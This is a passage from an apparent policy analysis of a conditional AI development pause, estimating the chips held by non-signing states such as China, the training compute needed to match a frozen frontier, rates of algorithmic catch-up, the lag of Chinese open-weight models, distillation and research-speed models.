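King estimates that China could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e in total. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American frontier laboratories use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining buyers reduces this to 9 million. The lower bound comes from deals that companies or journalists have disclosed. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, and ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million supports that. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to China, and King knows of none that gives this figure to the US government.

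Whether rented chips belong in a holdout's total depends on the country where they are located. If Malaysia signed and China did not, Malaysia could end ByteDance's access to 90,000 H100e, which would then count toward the signers' total. If Malaysia also stayed out, ByteDance could keep using them. The owner matters too, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and an American order to these five companies would affect data centres far outside the United States. But a government that wanted the chips could seize a foreign-owned site. The cautious rule would count a chip as covered only if the pause binds both its owner and the state where it is located.

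On 16 November 2026 the American government moved to limit sales of chips to data centres abroad that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to them, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A limit on new sales would not by itself end Chinese companies' access to chips they already rent.

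Rented chips abroad seem useful for large training runs. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that such chips are much use for this, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. But the chips in a training run have to exchange data very quickly only with one another, which they can do inside one building in Malaysia, however far away the engineers are. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggests that rules against exporting Chinese users' data are the bigger obstacle, but a government that had decided to race through a pause could waive those rules.

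### Everyone else

If the United States has 72% of the compute and China about 10%, everyone else shares 18%, or 3.6 million H100e out of 20 million. That share is split among the Gulf states, Europe, Japan, India, South-East Asia and others, so most of these countries can have no more than a few per cent each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan, all long-standing powers in scientific computing, as marginal in AI supercomputers. It also notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, as the Tencent deal in Japan illustrates.

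One per cent of the world's chips at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e, twice the size of the largest AI data centre in September 2024. A country with a small share of the world's chips could still own enough to have led AI development two years earlier.

### With and without new supply

A holdout's chip stock next year will be the chips that survive from this year plus those it buys, makes or smuggles in. Purchases probably matter most to signers, because signers control most of the supply.

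Suppose China is a holdout from the end of 2026. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to the 1.8 million H100e China had a year earlier gives about 2.7 million, without counting smuggled chips, licensed imports or other Chinese makers. Suppose also that 10% of the chips fail each year and that Huawei makes 500,000 H100e in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. Nvidia might make 50 million H100e in 2027, and Epoch AI expects its output to approach 100 million a year by 2028. The table compares a complete cut-off with a policy that lets China buy 5% of Nvidia's output. It also shows a smaller holdout with the same failure rate, 1% of the world's chips and no chip factories, which buys 1% of Nvidia's output if exports continue.

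| Holdout | End of 2026 (H100e) | End of 2028, supply cut | End of 2028, exports continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.7 million | 3.6 million | 10.9 million |
| Small holdout without factories | 500,000 | 405,000 | 1.9 million |

The failure rate and the 2027 figures are assumptions, and a pause might reduce demand for chips, but the comparison does not depend much on them. A cut-off keeps China's stock at about a third of what it would otherwise be and leaves a small holdout with less than a quarter.

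The assumption that China would buy 5% is moderate. According to Epoch AI, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China made up about 15% of its sales while they were legal. Their share of the computing power Nvidia sold was smaller, since the best known of them, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200 from the same period.

By November 2026 the two governments had already partly cut off China's supply of chips. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, but then stopped shipping them. Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so these would add about a fifth to the 2.7 million.

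Signers also have more leverage than usual because manufacturers cannot meet the demand for chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing and that new factories take years to build. Chipmakers that stopped selling to holdouts would therefore have little trouble finding other buyers. Nvidia's interim chief executive made the same point about the new American rules, which she expects to have no effect on the company's revenue.

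But some chips would get through a cut-off. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China grew from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while export controls were in force. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, China would have about 900,000 more H100e at the end of 2028 than the table shows for a complete cut-off.

A conditional pause also gives holdouts time to stockpile. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms built up a reserve of more than 10 million stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei chips. If a draft treaty would end chip sales once signers reached 95% coverage, holdouts would have a strong reason to buy as many chips as they could beforehand. Signers would do better to restrict sales to non-signers as soon as they sign, even though their duty to pause starts later.

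Chip failure and aging help much less than a cut-off does. How fast AI chips wear out in service is disputed, and Epoch AI says only that they generally last several years. If 5% of a stock failed each year, 77% would be left after five years. At 10% a year, 59% would be left, and at 25%, 24% would be. A holdout without outside support might well have a failure rate near the top of this range. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. However, a holdout could use parts from broken machines to keep others running and save its best chips for training.

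Even the highest of these failure rates is too low to contain a holdout whose methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as it has historically, two-thirds of the holdout's chips would have to fail every year to keep it where it was. Chips that last several years do not fail that fast. A cut-off therefore keeps a holdout's position from improving quickly but cannot make it worse.

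### From chips to training runs

In a large training run an H100 falls well short of its full speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from other chips. At 40% of full speed, an H100 running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate as of September 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If each H100e delivers about 3.45 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, a run of that size and length would take about 145,000 H100e, which is 0.7% of a world stock of 20 million or 0.3% of 50 million.

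The result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The 10^15 figure is for 16-bit operations, and an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit ones. Epoch AI believes the major laboratories now use 8-bit formats widely in training. A developer that used them throughout training would need only about 72,000 H100e.

No comparable estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026. Their developers do not publish the compute they used, and their largest runs may well have exceeded Grok 4's. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would need about 1.45 million H100e for 100 days, or 2.9% of a stock of 50 million. The next table shows how long runs of both sizes would take if holdouts pooled all their chips.

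| Outside share | H100e (stock of 20 million) | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 5 × 10^27 | H100e (stock of 50 million) | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 million | 3.6 days | 36 days | 10 million | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| 5% | 1 million | 14 days | 145 days | 2.5 million | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 72 days | 2 years | 500,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |

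With 5% of the chips that existed at the end of 2025, holdouts could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks, and with 20%, in under four days. Raising the trigger from 80% to 95% would give signers about eleven more days. Even with a 99% trigger, holdouts would need less than three months.

Actual holdouts would be slower, because they would not pool all their chips. The chips are spread across many sites and companies, and most are busy serving customers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Developers can split a training run across several sites, but the connections between buildings are much slower than those inside one.

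One site is often enough, which weakens this objection. The 90,000 H100e that ByteDance has arranged to use in Malaysia could complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over five months. Tencent's chips in Japan would take about thirteen months. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world held about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace has continued, the largest site at the end of 2026 holds something like 1.5 million H100e, more than an entire 5% outside share would have held at the end of 2025.

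Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, which it compares to xAI's entire stock at the end of 2025, some months after xAI released Grok 4. If the smuggled chips were all in one place and working, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks. But they are scattered among many buyers, and some small dealers sell only a few dozen a month.

China's whole stock at the end of 2025, without rented chips, would need about eight days on paper to finish the smaller run. If its engineers could not get useful work out of Huawei's chips, the Nvidia and AMD chips alone would need sixteen days, or a little over five months for the run ten times larger. The uncertainty about Chinese software therefore changes the time by a factor of two, which is small compared with the margin by which China's stock exceeds what it needs.

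### What parity would demand of coverage

Under the strictest of the three aims, no holdout may match the frozen frontier while the pause lasts. The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the number of chips signers could then tolerate:

N = F / (10^15 × 0.4 × T)

F is the training compute of the best model on the day the pause begins, T is the length of the pause in seconds, and N is the number of H100e that would take the whole pause to reproduce that model. The share of the world stock outside the pause has to stay below N divided by that stock.

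For a one-year pause and a frontier model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, N is about 40,000 H100e. That is 0.2% of a stock of 20 million, so signers would need 99.8% coverage. If the best model took ten times as much compute, N would be 400,000, or 0.8% of a stock of 50 million, and the required coverage would be 99.2%. The tolerable share is inversely proportional to the length of the pause, so in the second case a two-year pause would need 99.6% coverage. A six-month pause would raise the tolerable share to only 1.6%, so a 95% trigger would still be too loose.

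Triggers of 80% and 95% therefore cannot meet the parity aim on chip counts alone, whatever the exact size of the frontier run. With 50 million H100e in the world, 95% coverage would be enough for a one-year pause only if the best model had taken more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP to train, over sixty times the estimate for Grok 4.

Current chip counts are too uncertain for anyone to verify 99.2% coverage. Of the 20 million chips at the end of 2025, that coverage would leave out 160,000, and the estimated range for chips smuggled into China is about eight times as wide as that. Koopmanschap and Barten think signers could miss a site of up to 100,000 H100e. A site that size could finish a training run as large as Grok 4's in about five months.

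A limit on the largest holdout's chips would be more useful than a limit on the total. None of ten unconnected holdouts with 40,000 H100e each could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year, although together they would have ten times the limit for one. Signers who trusted their intelligence about cooperation between holdouts could then accept an outside share of 2% instead of the 0.2% that the pooled calculation allows. But holdouts may start to cooperate once the pause begins, or one of them may rent the others' chips.

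These calculations assume that a holdout already has the knowledge and staff to train a frontier model, which most of the states that might stay out don't have. But they also understate the risk to the signers by assuming that the compute needed to match the frozen frontier stays the same throughout the pause.

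## Matching the frozen frontier: cheaper training, copying and observed lags

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an AI model has already reached. It happens because later developers have better methods and cleaner data, know from the start that the capability is within reach, and can learn from the outputs of models that already have it. As a result, a holdout that lacks the chips to reproduce the best model on the day a pause begins may be able to do so a year later with the same chips.

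### How researchers measure catch-up progress

The usual method starts with a capability level, such as a score on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The researcher lists the models that have reached that level and keeps each one that took less training compute than any before it. A straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale and release dates along the bottom, gives the yearly rate. If compute falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

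C(t) = C(0) / r^t

where C(0) is the compute of the first model to reach the level.

Ho and co-authors, who estimated the threefold yearly fall, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate for models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a trend line at each of twelve score levels. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his confidence in each line was 57-fold, which the title rounds up. After allowing for other research, he settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

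He checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher on the tests with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. That is a fall of more than 40-fold a year in the training compute needed. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, so part of the saving in training was offset by the extra computing power needed to run it.

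An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects the published estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and a 2025 estimate by a team that also included Ho. The essay's own best guess is tenfold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 (pre-training only) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
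| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold (10- and 20-fold by other methods) | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges overlap so much that nobody can rule out either 3-fold or 20-fold. The first four estimates also miss some or all of the gain from post-training (later training on particular tasks and on reasoning), because companies publish little about the compute they spend on it. Epoch AI tries to account for this gain in its own guess.

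### The dispute over the higher figure

Readers of MIRI's analysis raised several objections, and Scher answered most of them. One critic suspected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result, because their developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods and any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that these models were not the main cause, but still preferred the median because one or two models had changed the average so much.

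The critic also noted that the results ranged from about 2-fold a year at one score level to 30,000-fold at another. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any single number from this method, but replied that the rate was at least tenfold at nine of the twelve levels, which is hard to reconcile with a true rate of threefold a year.

Two of the criticisms were that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. Both problems make catch-up look faster than it is, and Scher acknowledged them as limitations.

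They disagreed more about reasoning models, which developers have trained since 2024 to work through a problem before answering. The critic argued that these models use extra compute each time they run, so training compute no longer reflects all the compute needed for a given level of performance. Scher treats reasoning as an improvement in method like any other, and compared it to the adoption of the transformer. He also considers running costs small for anyone planning serious harm, citing a study in which AI models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His point about running costs is strong when one successful use does the damage, but weaker when the danger is AI that automates research, because a holdout would need to run many copies for months.

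The last objection was that most developers of leading closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, do not disclose their training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made that line less steep. Scher had left such models out to keep the project small. The critic expected that, overall, leaving them out understates progress.

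Scher and the critic ended with similar forecasts. Scher predicted that by the end of September 2026, matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would take a twentieth of the estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train it. The critic predicted about a thirteenth. The forecasts are now hard to check because Artificial Analysis has changed its index. The DeepSeek model scored 65.9 on the 2025 version, while the best model in the world scored 65 on the version in use in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

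Scher's longest lines suggest a rate near the middle of the disputed range. Three of them, each based on six to eight models, run from March 2023 to the summer of 2025 and have rates of 9-fold, 11-fold and 16-fold. The steepest lines cover a year or less, around the time reasoning models arrived, and such a jump may not come every year. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable central figure for planning a pause, with threefold and twentyfold as alternatives that signers should take seriously.

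### Better algorithms or better data

Epoch AI's essay argues that better algorithms alone are unlikely to cut training compute tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. The essay offers two other explanations, both relevant to what a holdout could do.

One is better data, which according to the essay accounts for most of the gain. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily and add text written by other models. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. DistilBERT, an early experiment in training on data from a stronger model, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model with about 3% of the compute.

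The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold for each year of progress. The paper presents this estimate with caution, as it goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

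If data is the main cause of falling compute requirements, holdouts can catch up in sudden steps, since a good dataset is easy to copy and gives whoever obtains it most of the benefit at once. If scale is the main cause, a holdout with few chips gains less, because the better methods that would let it match the frontier with a smaller run also work less well in smaller runs. Compute requirements would then stop falling at the historical rate before they came within reach of a very small holdout, though nobody has tested at what size of run this would happen.

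### What the rates mean in chips

Reproducing Grok 4's training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100e at today's efficiency. The table shows how that number falls at each rate of efficiency improvement, and when it drops below 10,000 H100e, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit for finding a site.

| Yearly fall | At the start | After one year | After two years | Below 10,000 H100e after |
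|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 145,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 29 months |
| 10-fold | 145,000 | 14,500 | 1,450 | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 145,000 | 7,250 | 360 | 11 months |

Under the parity criterion, signers need to know the largest stock of chips that would still be too small. A holdout does best to wait while methods improve and then train at the last possible moment. If a pause lasts T years, the best length for the final run is 1/ln r years, or about eleven months at 3-fold, five at 10-fold and four at 20-fold. The stock that would just be enough is

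N = F × e × ln r / (k × r^T)

F is the compute that the frontier model took, e is about 2.718, and k is the FLOP that one H100e performs in a year at 40% of full speed, about 1.26 × 10^22. The formula holds if T is longer than the final run.

| Yearly fall | Tolerable stock, one-year pause | Tolerable stock, two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 H100e | 20,000 H100e |
| 3-fold | 40,000 H100e | 13,000 H100e |
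| 10-fold | 25,000 H100e | 2,500 H100e |
| 20-fold | 16,000 H100e | 800 H100e |

If the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, a one-year pause is about as safe as it would be if methods stood still, because a holdout that waits for better methods loses nearly as much from the shorter training time as it gains from needing less compute. The rate matters much more in a two-year pause. If the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, one holdout with about 800 H100e, or 0.004% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, could match Grok 4 before the pause ended. No count of the world's chips is nearly precise enough to detect a gap that small.

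Grok 4 is also a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs. In July 2025 it scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A month later OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's. In January 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A holdout could complete a run of that size in 100 days with about 1,700 H100e.

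That is an 86-fold reduction in compute from Grok 4 in less than seven months, but xAI's inefficiency accounts for much of it. The reduction from GPT-5 is 11-fold in under six months, though Kimi K2.5 was nearly two points behind. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models as speculative. Still, signers who estimate a holdout's needs from the largest known training run could start with a figure several times too high. They should use the most efficient model at the frontier, if its developer will tell them how much compute its training used.

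These figures also err in the other direction, because they cover only the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A holdout with exactly 1,700 H100e would have none left for experiments to find out which methods work.

### How far behind the followers are

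Competition between laboratories provides evidence that does not depend on estimates of training compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If capability depended only on chips, the Chinese companies would be years behind. Researchers have measured the gap in several ways, often by comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

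Epoch AI compared the two groups on its own index in May 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the offensive cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports their results on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks that a model had to attack without help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's general ability from 16 benchmarks in five fields. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and measures how long open models took to reach each score after a closed model had passed it.

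| Measurement | Lag behind the leading closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

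Whether developers could see the tests in advance explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leaders. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it roughly equalled in DeepSeek's report. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, it beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92%. CAISI is a US agency with an interest in how Chinese models rank, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and the private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models* show a similar lag. Some of those private results may exaggerate the gap slightly, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies whose faults can lower the scores.

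Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, initially looked closer to the American frontier than it did in tests of cyberattacks. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in comparisons of front-end coding, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted with earlier estimates of an American lead of 6 to 12 months. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index that month but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing browser exploits, it never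 ran its own code on a target, while the American models did so in about 20 of 41.

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a more favourable finding from Bloomberg Intelligence. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Chinese models trailed US models by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. But LiveBench is only one test, and a gap in scores doesn't measure how many months behind the models are. In late November, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

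The lag has also changed over time. It was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since. On cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in its latest tests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then loses its lead as others work out what it did and replicate it. If so, a lag measured just after an advance is longer than usual, and signers should be wary of basing a threshold on it.

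For a holdout with the resources of a leading Chinese company, four to ten months is a fair estimate of the time to reach the frozen frontier. Signers should plan with the low end, since it is worse to expect a holdout too late than too early. Nearly all these studies count from each model's public release, so they understate the distance to any stronger model that a leader has finished but not released. A pause that froze development at the level of such unreleased models would begin with a larger gap.

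### What followers copy, and what is left when leaders stop

These lags exist while the leaders are still working, publishing and selling access to their models. A pause would change those conditions, so whether holdouts keep catching up at the same pace depends on how they have been doing it.

One way to match the frontier is to copy its methods. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had disclosed only limited information. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Much of the benefit comes from knowing that something works, because this tells researchers where to put their effort. Methods also spread through gossip and through staff who change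 employers.

If leaders stop, everything they have published remains available, and so does the knowledge that their models are possible. The supply of new methods ends if signers stop publishing. Unpublished methods are harder to contain, because researchers whose work a pause has halted may take jobs in countries that have not joined. But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and the money that Chinese companies still spend on experiments suggests that they have to work out a lot for themselves.

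Open weights are the channel that signers can control least. As AISI points out, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and copies can run unmonitored on private systems. A holdout with no AI industry can therefore start from the best open model without training anything, which would put it four to ten months behind the frontier by the measurements above. It would still need skilled people and chips to improve the model.

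If the companies that release the strongest open models are in countries that sign, the best open model stops improving when the pause begins. If China stays out and its companies keep releasing weights, every other holdout gets each new model for free. This would be much worse for signers than China's share of the world's chips suggests, because a country with a hundredth of China's chips could still have a model nearly as good as China's best.

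The third channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is probably the largest of the advantages that only followers have. Epoch AI estimates that it cuts the compute needed to match a broad set of capabilities several-fold, but by less than tenfold. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

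Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

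A distilled model loses more ability the smaller it is. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1, which scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems, into smaller Qwen models, the largest scored 73% and the smallest 29%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A developer that distils still has to train its model by trial and error to reason well in varied settings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. That seems plausible, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, so a student model would learn little from their answers.

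Most proposals leave existing models in use, so the strongest models would remain on sale and a holdout could keep collecting their outputs indefinitely. Signers could refuse access to customers in non-signing states, but those customers can buy through intermediaries. Signers could also make the outputs less useful for copying. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October and that companies hide the reasoning their models write before answering. None of this affects outputs that holdouts have already collected.

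MIRI's 20-fold estimate depends partly on this access. Scher included distilled models because developers will normally use whatever models exist to help train the next ones, though he noted that some developers restrict access to theirs. A holdout that signers had cut off from their models would probably catch up more slowly than his figure implies. One reader suggested that if distillation explains most of the savings, the policy consequences are less serious, because someone must first build the expensive model. In a pause, the expensive models at the frozen frontier have already been built, so this argument applies only to capabilities beyond it.

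Events in November 2026 gave partial evidence of what happens when leaders restrict two of these advantages. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers had made distillation harder. Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with the new defences. Tom's Hardware relayed an estimate that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to about nine. This forecast was made within weeks of the changes, and the restrictions on chips and distillation came too close together to separate their effects. If the forecast is roughly right, such restrictions delay parity by a few months but do not prevent it.

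The loss of new material would matter little in the first months of a pause. A follower four months behind is still learning from models the leaders have already released, and can keep doing so until it catches up. The observed lag is therefore a fair guide to how long a well-equipped holdout would take to reach the frozen frontier, though the slower final stretch in Gan's model might add some months.

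The lag does not show how fast a holdout would advance after catching up. Distillation lets a developer reach the teacher model's level with less compute, but not surpass it. The holdout would also run out of methods to copy. Epoch AI observes that many of the most notable advances, including modern language models built on the transformer and the first reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute than the companies that copied them. A holdout that had caught up would have to make the next such advance with its own researchers and chips.

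## Going past the frozen frontier with few chips and few people

A holdout that has matched the frozen frontier can go beyond it by training a larger model with the methods it already has, or by finding methods that get more out of each chip. Training a larger model takes only chips, and holdouts with 5% of the chips projected for the end of 2026 could complete a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about two months. How fast a holdout can find better methods depends on its researchers and experiments, and on how far AI can replace either.

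### A model of research

Most estimates of how fast such research would go rely on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form it has two parts:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

R = K^α × L^(1−α)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which combines research compute (K) with the number of researchers (L). The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent β measures how much harder proportional improvements become to find as methods get more efficient. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, since teams working side by side often try the same things. Doubling research effort doubles progress when λ = 1 and increases it by less when λ is lower.

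If the number of researchers stays the same, the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power λα. If that exponent is 0.5, a holdout with as many equally good researchers as the leaders but a hundredth of their research compute would progress at a tenth of their speed, since the square root of 1/100 is 1/10. With an exponent of 1 it would progress at a hundredth of their speed, and with an exponent of 0 it would keep up with them. The calculations below set λ to 1, so the exponent is α.

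Ho and Whitfill estimate α from spending. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, α equals the share that goes to compute. They guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75 and use 0.67. A later paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), cites the same estimate but assigns 0.67 to researchers, which leaves 0.33 for compute. One of the two is probably a mistake, and the spending argument supports 0.67 for compute. A holdout with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would progress at 5% of their speed if α is 0.67 and 22% if it is 0.33.

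A fixed exponent also assumes that researchers can always make up for missing compute to the same degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies swap compute for staff when the relative price changes. A fixed exponent corresponds to an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is higher, either input can largely replace the other, and if it is lower, the scarcer input limits progress.

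Their basic version gave 2.58, so researchers could replace compute fairly well. They then assumed that what counts is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

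The data cannot settle which version is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for the same company and year, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result in particular could be badly off.

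*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought, examines an intermediate formula. It implies an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of about 0.83, which makes them complements, though not strict ones. The table shows what each assumption means for a holdout with a hundredth of the leaders' research compute and the same number of researchers.

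| Assumption | Speed of progress relative to the leaders |
|---|---|
| Exponent of 0.33 (Whitfill and colleagues) | 22% |
| Elasticity of 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu), with two-thirds of the weight on compute | 20% |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 10% |
| Elasticity of 0.83 (Davidson's formula) | 6% |
| Exponent of 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 5% |
| Elasticity of zero (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | 1% |

An exponent of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the published range allows speeds from about a tenth to about twice what that exponent implies. Holdouts with few chips will usually have fewer researchers too, which slows them further.

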